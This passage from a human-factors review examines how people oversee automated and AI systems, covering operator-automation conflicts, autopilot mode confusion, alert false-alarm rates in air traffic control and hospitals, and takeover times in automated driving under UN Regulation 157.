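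Nine of the 13 nevertheless kept trying to identify the target. The robot's behaviour surprised them, but they said they had not noticed the battery failure or the other changes on the screen. The eye tracker showed that none of them had looked at the battery icon. They spent about 95% of their viewing time on the video, compared with 82% for the four operators who let the robot go. Their heart rates averaged about 17 beats per minute above the resting level, compared with about 3 for the other four.

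*Authority sharing in human-robot systems* (Mercier, Tessier and Dehais, 2010), an earlier report on the same set-up, records in more detail which signs the operators looked at. Ten of 14 operators persisted, and seven of those ten had looked at one or two of the three signs. Two had looked at both the new mode and the "return to base" message, but not at the battery. The four who understood the conflict had all looked at the battery and at least one other sign. This suggests that showing operators what the system is doing isn't enough if they miss the reason, which supports EASA's demand for a root cause. The two reports probably share participants, so adding their counts together would be a mistake.

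The robot also contributed to the conflict, because it kept to its plan without accounting for the person steering it the other way. A system that met EASA's objectives would at least have to detect the disagreement and explain its actions.

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, tested a way to break the deadlock. They randomly assigned 23 people to two groups. In the group without help, 8 of 12 persisted with the target. For the other group, the video disappeared for one second, an explanation took its place for three seconds, and then the video returned with the explanation on top for another three. The robot stood still during this time. All 11 people noticed the failure, and 10 let the robot return. The remaining person understood the warning but thought there was enough power left.

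This is a large effect for such a small experiment. It is unclear which part of the intervention helped, because the group that received it got a blank screen, a plain explanation and a stationary robot all at once. Removing a display that a pilot is using close to the ground would also be risky. The person who carried on deliberately had a different problem from the others. They had the same information as the robot but disagreed about what to do, and better displays alone would not resolve that disagreement.

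### Autopilots that change mode unnoticed

The robot's operators could see that it was behaving strangely, but an autopilot may change what it is doing without any obvious sign, particularly when the pilot is busy. In *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014) looked for a way to detect such changes before anyone flies with the system.

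A Petri net is a diagram in which tokens move from one state to another when events occur. Here, one token represents the autopilot's actual mode and another represents the mode the pilot has reason to believe it is in. Both tokens move when the pilot changes the mode or sees it change, but only the first moves when the autopilot changes mode without the pilot seeing it. Any later step that requires both tokens to be in the old state is then blocked, and searching for blocked steps reveals the potential conflict.

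The researchers designed an autopilot with features of several real ones, found three such conflicts in it, and tested them on ten light-aircraft pilots in a simulator. They had told the pilots to expect unusual behaviour and trained them to explain and recover from all three situations. One pilot avoided the first conflict by slowing down in advance, and another never flew fast enough to trigger the third.

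| What the autopilot did | Pilots affected | Noticed the conflict | Resolved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbed after an instruction to level off, because the speed was near the limit | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Disconnected after a brief overspeed | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Levelled off during a descent, because the speed was near the limit | 9 | 8 | 1 |

The unexpected climb was the most dangerous because the controller had ordered the pilots to level off to avoid another aircraft 600 feet above. Eight of the nine pilots climbed past the safe height. In the debriefing, all eight said they had noticed neither the mode change nor the climb, although the experimenters had judged from one pilot's reactions that he or she had detected a conflict. The pilots said they had been busy entering the controller's instructions into the autopilot.

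When the autopilot disconnected, nobody was controlling the aircraft's path. The overspeed alarm suppressed the alarm for the disconnection. All ten pilots noticed anyway, because they were close to their target height and watching the altimeter. They still took 3 to 37 seconds to make a relevant response, although they only had to press the autopilot button.

In the interrupted descent, most pilots saw that something was wrong but couldn't explain it. Only one said afterwards that they had understood the autopilot's behaviour, and the others thought it had failed. It had in fact followed a combination of two rules, one that made it climb near the speed limit and another that made it level off when the target height was inconsistent with a climb.

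These figures don't measure how often such conflicts occur in service, because the researchers built the flight around known weak points. The pilots also had less experience with automation than airline pilots, and they all met the conflicts in the same order. The experiment is still discouraging for partial authority, because the pilots had practised shortly before and the autopilot was fairly simple. A Petri net would also be harder to build for a system like Proxima. It requires a list of the system's modes and the rules for changing between them, which is much easier to write for a conventional autopilot than for a system that negotiates tasks in ordinary language.

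### Who may change the division

With adaptive automation, the system reassigns tasks, for example when it detects that a pilot is overloaded. With adaptable automation, which Tessier and Dehais call adjustable autonomy, the person reassigns them. With mixed initiative, either the person or the system can reassign tasks.

The argument for adaptive automation is that the people who most need help may be too busy to ask for it. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser make this case for operators who supervise several air and ground vehicles. In their simulated reconnaissance mission, an operator had to identify targets, plan routes, handle communications and spot changes on the display. Deciding which of these to hand over would have been another task. Tessier and Dehais add that a system can react faster than a person. The drawback is that the end user can't take over whenever they think the system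 is wrong. Adaptable automation lets them do so, but performance may suffer if they respond slowly or choose poorly.

Experiments have not shown a clearly best way to decide when the level of automation should change. In one, 36 people trained for three hours on a simulated industrial process and then operated it for four hours, partly in noise and partly in quiet. For some, the level of automation changed with events, for others it changed with their performance, and the rest changed it themselves. No group performed clearly better than the others. Those who set the level themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident. Those whose automation responded to their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

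In another experiment, people supervised several simulated drones while the level of automation changed, either in response to their performance or as time passed. Performance did not differ significantly between the two groups, so any benefit of adaptive automation may come partly from the change itself, which draws attention back to the task, rather than from good timing. That would fit the complacency experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, in which people caught far more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. However, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two methods are equally good, and good timing might help only under heavier workloads.

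This gives designers some reason to let the person decide by default, since it seems to keep them more involved with no clear drawback. That default isn't enough for a single-pilot aircraft, because a pilot who has lost consciousness can't hand anything over. EASA's objective on reassigning tasks is broad enough to let either the person or the system make the change. Tessier and Dehais favour mixed initiative, if designers tune it properly, but point out that earlier proposals had not settled who should prevail when the person and the system disagree. It would probably be safer for the system to propose ordinary reassignments and wait for the pilot to agree. Designers could then reserve automatic changes for cases where the pilot doesn't respond, and would have to make each change obvious.

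### How well human-AI teams perform

The broader evidence gives little reason to assume that an AI teammate improves decisions. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues in which people and AI working together did not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. Partial authority divides decisions between people and AI, and the teams did worse at making decisions than at creating content.

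That comparison is a little unfair to a system such as Proxima, which is meant to replace a second pilot, not to outperform the best possible solo operator, so a comparison with human teams is more relevant. Gao and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Demir and colleagues in which teams of people and AI could match non-expert human teams but not expert ones. They also report that mixed teams respond more slowly than human teams to unforeseen events. Airline crews are expert teams, and unforeseen events are a major reason for having two pilots. However, the 2017 study predates the language models that now make ordinary conversation with a machine practical, so it may underestimate current systems.

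Work on air traffic control has a different motive, which is to handle more traffic. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, identify controllers' ability to monitor the airspace as the main limit on its capacity, and expect traffic to grow by about 2% a year. One response is to use automation up to seven days before the flights, when people have ample time to review its recommendations. This avoids much of the difficulty of sharing control in real time, but it can't help with conflicts that develop during flight.

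The framework proposed by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, which also covers railways and power grids, would let a system select how it interacts with the operator and learn from the operator's feedback. It is a design proposal, not a trial of a finished teammate. They also describe GridOptions, a tool already in use in the control room of an electricity network. To reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance, it presents evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. This resembles the reasoned alternatives that EASA wants from a collaborating system, although GridOptions' operators still make every decision themselves.

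## Can alerts tell a person when to step in?

Under partial authority, the end user still follows the operation and may notice a problem without an alert. A supervisor of a dozen drones under upon-alerting authority is probably looking at something else and relies on an alert to know when to step in. If no alert comes, nothing prompts the supervisor to act and, on a literal reading of EASA's 2024 definition, the supervisor has no authority to do so.

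### What can trigger an alert

An AI system's uncertainty about its own outputs can trigger an alert. EASA notes that machine-learning systems may be able to estimate this uncertainty, and that a monitoring function can use the estimates. For example, a drone that lands by camera might alert its supervisor whenever its confidence in the landing spot falls below 95%.

Another trigger is a condition the developers did not design for. Some of these are easy to detect, such as a wind speed above the limit. It is much harder to tell whether a camera image differs from the ones the system learned from, a task known as out-of-distribution detection. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) examined methods for this task using a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway. Simple detectors often give familiar and unfamiliar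 inputs overlapping scores, so any threshold will miss some unfamiliar images and flag some familiar ones. It also isn't obvious what should count as unfamiliar. A network that has learned from rainy days and clear nights, but never from a rainy night, may still handle one well, which would make an alert unnecessary.

An independent monitor is a separate component that checks the system's behaviour against a safety limit, for example by comparing the drone's height with a terrain map. It doesn't need information about how the AI reached its decision.

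Finally, an alert can follow a rule about the outcome, such as "tell me if a drone is two minutes late or within 30 metres of a building". *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2003) describes assistants built to watch over teams of soldiers, robots and vehicles for a human controller. Many of their alerts concern the plan, such as when a team member is late or out of position. Others report a broken policy, a system fault or enemy activity, or predict one of these problems. An outcome rule works whatever the cause of the problem, but an alert sent only after the rule is broken may come too late to help.

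### Why a confident error escapes

An alert based on low confidence can catch only the errors the system is unsure about, even if the system is calibrated. In a calibrated system, confidence matches accuracy, so 90% of the decisions made with 90% confidence are correct. Suppose such a system makes 9,500 decisions with 99.5% confidence and 500 with 90% confidence. About 48 of the first group and 50 of the second will be wrong. An alert for decisions below 95% confidence flags the whole second group and none of the first, so it misses almost half of the errors.

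Real systems can do worse, because a system may look perfectly calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated for particular inputs, as in an artificial example Valentin gives. A drone, for instance, might be overconfident at dusk and underconfident at noon, and the two errors could cancel out in the test results. The supervisor would then get too few alerts at dusk and needless ones at noon.

Valentin also discusses feature collapse, in which a network represents a new input in nearly the same way as a familiar one. If the network represents the flat roof of a lorry as it does a landing pad, it assigns the roof the same high confidence. Raising the threshold wouldn't help much, since the system would then flag real landing pads too. A terrain map or a rule about distance from vehicles might catch the error, because neither depends on the network's confidence.

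### How likely is an alert to be true?

A monitor that watches for errors is right when it flags a real error (a hit) or gives no alert about a correct decision, the outcome everyone wants most of the time. It is wrong when it gives no alert about a real error (a miss) or flags a correct decision (a false alarm).

A monitor that catches most errors can still produce mostly false alarms. For example, an AI system might err in 1% of its decisions, with a monitor that flags 90% of the errors and 5% of the correct decisions. Out of 10,000 decisions, 100 are wrong, and the monitor flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 correct decisions. The supervisor therefore receives 585 alerts, of which about 15% are true.

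Now suppose the developers improve the AI so that it errs in only 0.1% of decisions, and leave the monitor alone.

| Per 10,000 decisions | AI errs in 1% | AI errs in 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 10 |
| Hits | 90 | 9 |
| Misses | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 500 |
| All alerts | 585 | about 509 |
| Share of alerts that are true | about 15% | about 2% |

When the AI improves, each alert from the same alarm is less likely to indicate a real error. The supervisor has only 13% fewer alerts to check, but now has to check about 56 to find one real error, compared with six or seven before.

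If the AI errs at rate *e*, and the monitor has hit rate *h* and false-alarm rate *f*, the chance that an alert is true is *eh* / (*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*). With a 90% hit rate, for half of the alerts to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.9% for an AI that errs 1% of the time and 0.09% for one that errs 0.1% of the time. The monitor's false-alarm rate therefore has to fall about as fast as the AI's error rate to keep its alerts equally credible. This assumes that the hit rate stays at 90%, which is optimistic if the remaining errors are subtle.

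Meanwhile, the absence of an alert becomes a more reliable sign that a decision is right. About one in 940 unflagged decisions is wrong with the first AI, and about one in 9,500 with the second. A supervisor who gradually stops worrying between alerts is responding sensibly to these odds, but is also less prepared for an error the AI doesn't flag.

### Acting on alerts and relying on silence

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of trusting an alert system, compliance and reliance. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that compliant operators quickly turn from their current task when an alarm sounds and start to respond. Operators who rely on the system take its silence to mean that all is well. Compliance and reliance are somewhat independent, and different factors affect each.

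Dixon and Wickens developed this idea in experiments with simulated drones. On the simplest version of their account, false alarms reduce compliance, because people learn that an alert often means nothing, and misses reduce reliance, because people learn to keep checking the raw data. These effects aren't fully separate, though. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reviews research in which false alarms have often harmed both performance and trust more than misses have.

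The same paper gives reasons to doubt that this holds everywhere. One earlier study found that misses and false alarms had similar effects on trust when people could easily recognise both as mistakes. The consequences also differ, because a train that fails to detect a person may kill them, whereas braking for a shadow only causes a delay. The two kinds of error can also occur together. In a fault-detection task, an AI that missed the real fault and highlighted a harmless area instead did people more harm than the two errors would have done separately.

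Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, had student pilots do a tracking task similar to flying while a cockpit display warned them of nearby traffic. As false alerts became more common, the pilots complied with them less, but their tracking improved. They were probably giving the alerts less attention, which is reasonable if most are false but dangerous because they could miss a real one.

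Wickens and Dixon pooled 20 studies in 2007 and estimated that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than no aid. This threshold is easy to misapply to alerts for rare errors. The monitor in the worked example is right about 95% of the time, yet 85% of its alerts are false. A monitor that never sounded would be right 99% of the time. Laboratory tasks also tend to include far more faults than real operations do, so an aid that meets the threshold in a laboratory could still be a nuisance at work.

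### Conflict alerts in air traffic control

When many alerts are false, people may ignore the true ones or respond to them late, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. Air traffic control is a good place to look for it because radar systems have long warned controllers when two aircraft are getting too close. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, has raised concerns about how controllers respond. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2006) cited 11 accidents: ten in which an aircraft apparently flew into the ground while under the pilot's control, and one midair collision.

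*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) analysed radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts at centres that handle aircraft between airports. Forty-five per cent of the alerts were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58%. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that nobody acted on, but the study found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them more slowly. Controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came. A conference paper on nearly the same data, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), adds that aircraft lost their required separation no more often where false alerts were more common.

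This evidence comes from working professionals and suggests that people can tolerate many false alarms, but it transfers poorly to upon-alerting authority. The controllers were directing the traffic themselves, so they could often see whether an alert made sense, and had often dealt with the problem already. A supervisor who looks at a drone only after an alert has neither advantage. When a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied on the alerting system more but complied with it less. Supervisors might do the same, because every conflict is hard to visualise for someone who hasn't been following the traffic.

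The false-alarm rate was also fairly modest. Controllers still responded well when 45% of alerts were false, but we can't infer from this how they respond when nearly all are. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts at such centres were nuisances, as were 91% of warnings that an aircraft was too low. They based this on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded, so the estimate probably includes some correct alerts that gave the controller no new information. In West African upper airspace, *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) found that 313 of 315 conflict alerts (99%) over 11 months were false.

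The collision between an army helicopter and a passenger jet near Washington's Reagan airport in January 2025 shows that a correct alert may not be enough to prevent an accident. According to the NTSB (2026), the conflict alert first activated 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart. The Washington Times (2026) reports that it was one of nearly half a dozen conflict alerts that evening. The controller asked the helicopter crew whether they had the jet in sight and told them to pass behind it. The NTSB's final report (2026) concludes that he should have issued a safety alert to both aircraft, with positions and instructions to turn, climb or descend. His workload was high, and asking a question took less thought than composing such an alert. The controller's assistant heard the conflict alert while writing notes about other helicopters. The supervisor, who had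 been on duty in various positions for over four hours, did not recall it.

Desensitisation alone doesn't explain this, because the controller did respond, and he remembered noticing the conflict during his own scan of the traffic. Wilson (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the NTSB's board, lists desensitisation only as a concern, on the grounds that conflict alerts were common at that tower. Wilson more specifically criticises the alert for looking and sounding the same however severe the conflict was. Whether 26 seconds was long enough depends on takeover time.

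### Overridden alerts in hospitals

Hospitals have the largest record of people dismissing alerts. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it for problems such as allergies or dangerous drug combinations, and the doctor can usually override any warning. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (2022) counted about 4.4 million alerts at two Saudi hospitals, where staff overrode 95% of them. For inpatients, the software produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered.

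Recent override rates remain high but vary widely with the kind of alert. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025) reports a median of 87% for warnings about drug interactions. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports 59.6% for an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) found that clinicians overrode 37% (882 of 2,361) of warnings that a patient's genes affect how they process certain painkillers, and that this rate changed little from 2020 to 2024.

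An override isn't necessarily a mistake. In the blood-pressure study, the most common reason was that the doctor would measure the pressure again, which is a sensible response to a high reading. In the painkiller study, clinicians overrode 60% of alerts about patients who had used such drugs before and, going by the study's figures, only about 4% of the others. They seem to have used what they knew about the patient, although a drug that caused no obvious trouble before may still be risky. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overridden interaction alerts from the 62 providers who overrode most often and judged 68.2% of the overrides appropriate. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

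Even so, nearly a third of those 496 overrides were inappropriate, and some exposed patients to heart damage or sharp falls in blood pressure. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that clinicians who see many false alerts can start overriding them out of habit and miss the true ones. To tell whether this is happening, someone has to examine the overrides case by case rather than just count them.

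The comparison with upon-alerting authority is also imperfect because the roles are reversed. In a hospital, the software checks the decision of a doctor who already knows the case and has a reason for the prescription. A drone supervisor has no such knowledge, so they might comply with alerts more often or dismiss them for worse reasons.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Setting a monitor to miss fewer dangers usually means more false alarms, so the right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to independent safety monitors, compares two cases. An elevator door should almost never miss a person in the way, and a false alarm does little harm because people can take the stairs. Auto GCAS, which automatically steers a fighter jet away from the ground, must have very few false alarms because each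 one interrupts the mission, and pilots' trust in the system depended on keeping them rare.

The burden of an alert also depends on what the person has to do in response. If 2% of alerts are true, answering one is worthwhile only when the harm it could prevent is at least 56 times the burden of answering. An alert easily meets that threshold if the supervisor takes five seconds to look at a camera picture and the danger is a crash into a crowd. It is less clear that alerts meet it if each one ends a flight that is delivering medicine. Wickens and Colcombe's experiment also gives some support for accepting false alarms in traffic warnings, because systems prone to misses appeared to be worse than those prone to false alarms.

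Where many alerts are worthless, removing them is the easiest improvement. One medical centre described in *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* had 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. A redesign cut the number by 75%, and staff accepted the new system better. Even if the redesign removed only insignificant alerts, about two thirds of those left would still be insignificant. *Deterministic and stochastic interventions in reducing drug–drug interactions in inappropriate prescribing* (2026), which reviews such systems, concludes that the threshold for raising an alert can matter as much as the accuracy of the underlying drug database.

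Wilkins and colleagues took the idea further by estimating each alert's value to the controller. Their assistants suppress redundant warnings, such as a new alert each time a late vehicle falls a little further behind. Experts judged fewer than 10% of the resulting alerts unwanted. That is impressive compared with a children's intensive care unit that Wilkins and colleagues mention, where 86% of alarms were false. However, "unwanted" is a different measure from "false", and the developers had tailored the alerts to particular plans.

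### Adding independent monitors

Separate warnings help people notice failures. *Is Something Wrong?* (Gawron, 2019) describes a 1968 simulator study in which pilots missed 39 of 216 autopilot failures that left the controls dead. They missed fewer when they had a caution light.

Adding a second monitor can also increase the share of alerts that are true. Suppose two monitors, each as good as the one in the worked example, make their mistakes independently, and the supervisor gets an alert only when both flag the same decision. If the AI errs in 1% of 10,000 decisions, both monitors would flag 81 of the 100 errors and about 25 of the 9,900 correct decisions. About 77% of alerts would then be true, up from 15% with one monitor, but missed errors would rise from 10 to 19. If either monitor could trigger an alert alone, only one error would be missed, but just 9% of alerts would be true.

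These figures depend heavily on the monitors failing independently. Two monitors that use the same camera will both fail when the sun shines into it, and two neural networks trained on the same images may share blind spots. A radar altimeter and a camera are much less likely to fail together. Developers would need to show that the failures are unrelated, which is difficult when the failures that matter are rare.

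### Showing how serious an alert is, and why

Graded alerts separate urgent problems from minor ones. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) reports on a hospital with three grades. The system intercepted 96.91% of the prescriptions that raised a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that raised a warning and 0.99% of those that raised a reminder. Grading clearly affects which prescriptions are stopped, but these figures don't show that it improves judgement, because the hospital reserved the top grade for more serious problems and doctors have less freedom to ignore a mandatory alert. The more than 52,000 reminders seem to have achieved almost nothing except to give doctors more alerts to deal with.

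An alert could instead include an estimate of its own certainty. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested this by giving people an aid's yes-or-no judgement along with an estimate of its certainty. The aid was about as good at telling signals from noise as the monitor in the worked example, but people used it poorly. Their performance was close to that of the least efficient strategies the researchers considered, and well below that of pairs of people working together. Showing supervisors how certain an alert is may therefore help less than designers hope.

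Alerts that show the reasons for them seem more promising if the person can check those reasons quickly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. An alert reading "Vehicle on the runway", with a picture, meets this condition, unlike one reading "Anomaly score 0.93".

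Some hospitals require doctors to hear the reason for an alert before they can dismiss it. In *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, doctors had to contact a pharmacist, who explained the danger and gave them a password that changed daily. They still overrode 65.3% of alerts, including 111 involving drugs that should never be combined. Doctors knew about the risk but usually kept the prescription anyway. A phone call for every override would also be too slow for an aircraft.

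Involving the person in the diagnosis may help. Gawron describes an experiment in which 30 maritime students dealt with ship faults using one of two aids that gave the same advice. One aid diagnosed the fault automatically, and the other required students to enter values from the affected systems. Students with the automatic aid took more wrong actions. In an earlier experiment in the same series, false alarms made students check the systems more often but take longer to solve problems.

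None of these remedies addresses an error that raises no alert. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) proposes a system that handles more security alerts by itself when its operators are busy. It would record every case it handled so that a reviewer could later inspect the decision not to involve a person, and it would regularly send people a sample to review. Reviewers would find few rare errors through sampling alone. With the better AI in the worked example, a supervisor who checked 100 unflagged decisions a day would find a missed error about once every three months. An operator would probably have to plant errors to learn whether the monitor and the supervisor still catch them.

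## How quickly can a person take over?

An override can come too late even when the alert is true and the person notices it. In the collision near Washington, the conflict alert activated 26 seconds before impact. Whether that was long enough depends on what had to happen in that time.

### The time budget

An override works only if:

*time before harm > time to issue the alert + time to notice it + time to understand the situation + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine to respond*

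The time available is counted from when the problem arises, not from when the alert sounds, so a monitor that takes four seconds to detect a fault leaves the person four seconds less to respond. The last term is easy to forget, but a car at motorway speed takes several seconds to stop after the driver brakes, and an aircraft takes time to climb. Some terms can overlap, because a driver may brake before understanding why, so the sum is a cautious estimate.

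The three modes of authority affect different terms:

| Mode | Delay to ordinary actions | When the person has to step in |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Every action may wait for a check | Noticing and understanding are quick, if the person has really been checking |
| Partial | Only some actions wait | Noticing is fairly quick, but the person may first have to work out what the system decided |
| Upon-alerting | None | Noticing and understanding take longest, and nothing starts until the alert |

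If a system needs consent to act, the inequality applies to its correct decisions too, because a system that correctly decides to brake may still collide while waiting for an answer. A veto design limits this delay to the length of the veto period.

Suppose a system makes 300 decisions on a flight and each check takes four seconds. Under full authority, the checks add 20 minutes of waiting. Upon-alerting authority avoids that wait but might add ten seconds to a single intervention. Safety depends on whether any one delay is too long for the action it holds up, so total waiting time is a poor guide. The ten-second delay may be fatal even if most of the 20 minutes is harmless.

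### What driving experiments have measured

Far more measurements of takeover time come from driving than from any other activity. Researchers usually classify automated cars by the levels defined by SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 2 the driver has to watch the road throughout, while at Level 3 the driver may do something else until the car issues a takeover request. Level 3 is the closest match to upon-alerting authority, although the driver sits at the controls, looks after only one vehicle and can usually take over without being asked.

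*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Takeover time was measured from the request, or from the hazard if there was no request, to the driver's first intervention. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, but individual averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one of the fastest experiments, people only had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, while in the slowest they had a 60-second countdown.

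Some of the largest differences in takeover time came from the driver's situation. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, and closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, though few studies tested this. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, which suggests that experiments with repeated trials underestimate how long a driver would take in a first real emergency. Age had no consistent effect.

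Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had a large time budget than when they had a small one. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel, so a long takeover time does not always mean that the driver had difficulty.

In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton studied takeovers with no hazard ahead and no time pressure. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and took over when the car asked them to. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Drivers took longer when reading than when monitoring, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton concluded that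 designers should allow for the whole range of drivers rather than the average one.

That is good advice, but the 25.7 seconds may not hold in other conditions. A driver who takes that long with nothing at stake might take over much faster in an emergency. On the other hand, the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, so the drivers had plenty of practice and were never out of the loop for long. Someone who has been reading for an hour might do worse.

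In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, a typical urgent takeover took 2.15 seconds at Level 3 or above and 1.62 seconds at Level 2, with the same alert and secondary task. Upon-alerting authority would be well worth using if this half-second delay were the only drawback of no longer requiring people to watch the road.

### Touching the controls and regaining control

The full delay is probably longer than half a second, because these studies usually stop timing once the steering wheel has turned more than two degrees or the driver has pressed the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Drivers can do either without knowing what is happening around them.

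Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus (2024), in *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined data from two simulator experiments to measure how long drivers took to settle after taking over. Speed and weaving settled in eight to ten seconds, while heart rate and skin conductance took longer. Any driver who had to avoid a hazard would presumably do some of this weaving. But drivers in the studies reviewed in the paper had about six seconds' notice on average, so a driver would often reach the hazard before driving normally again.

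Other studies that Gruden and colleagues describe found longer periods. In three experiments, drivers said "stable" once they felt in full control, which took 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds on average. In another, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane, and this lasted for over five minutes. Gruden and colleagues also mention drivers who pressed the brake and then did nothing more to prevent a collision, and who would count as successes in a study of takeover times.

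A fast response can even be a bad sign. In one experiment they cite, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice, but their reactions were safest and least demanding with seven. A newer meta-analysis of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher braking and steering, more variable lane position and moderately more crashes. Drivers respond fastest when a crash is already close, so this doesn't mean that responding quickly causes crashes.

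Sekadakis and Yannis agree with Zhang and colleagues that alerts shorten takeover time and that larger time budgets lengthen it. But Sekadakis and Yannis found that drivers took over faster in heavy traffic and more slowly after urgent requests, while Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. The two reviews may have classified traffic and urgency differently. Until someone explains the disagreement, designers shouldn't rely on either review for the exact size of these effects.

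### How much notice is enough?

The average takeover time is a bad basis for deciding how much notice to give. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and pointed out that takeover times are skewed, with a minority of drivers taking far longer than most. Even if the notice is long enough for 99% of takeovers, a fleet of cars that issues 10,000 requests a day would still have 100 failures a day.

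Liang and colleagues propose that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. In the experiments they compared, researchers recommended 5 to 15 seconds' notice. On average, drivers took over in 2.65 seconds and had a buffer of 6 seconds, so most of the notice was for the time after they first touched the controls. Experiments commonly give seven seconds' notice, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this leaves drivers with poor situation awareness and may be too short for most people in real traffic.

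More notice is not always better, because a driver who gets a request long before anything looks wrong may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Weaver and DeLucia (2020), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving*, combined 51 experiments and found only weak evidence that short notice impairs driving. They found clearer evidence that other tasks impair takeovers, especially tasks that compete with driving for the same resources, such as reading, which occupies the eyes. They still recommend giving drivers more time.

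All this assumes that the car can detect the problem in advance. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios in Real-Vehicle Testing* (2025) reports road tests in which two cars alerted the driver to take over only about half a second before drifting out of their lanes. The average driver in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues would have needed about five times as long. Driver training could not make up for that, because the system had used almost all the available time before the alert.

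### What happens if the driver doesn't respond

Some drivers will not respond at all, perhaps because they are asleep or ill. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers this case for automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself within its lane at up to 130 km/h. The regulation applies to roads that have a barrier between opposing traffic and exclude pedestrians and cyclists.

The car first has to check that somebody is available to take over. It looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate head movements or use of the controls, and must have detected at least two of them in the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and within 15 seconds it must ask the driver to take over. These signs show that a driver is awake, but not that they are aware of the traffic, since a driver absorbed in a film also blinks.

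When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, the sequence is as follows:

1. The car issues a transition demand, its request to take over, with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. It also switches off any film or game on its own screens. It keeps driving in the meantime.
2. After four seconds at most, the car makes the demand more insistent and adds a physical warning, such as a vibration or a jerk of the brakes.
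3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. It turns on the hazard lights and slows to a standstill, normally braking no harder than 4 metres per second squared. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre.

A car with a severe fault may start the manoeuvre without waiting. If a collision is imminent, the car brakes or swerves by itself, because no driver could respond in time.

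At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about another 160 metres to stop at the normal braking limit. Together, these take roughly 19 seconds and 520 metres, unless the car slows down earlier. For an event known in advance, such as the car's motorway exit, the regulation requires a takeover demand early enough for the car to stop before reaching it.

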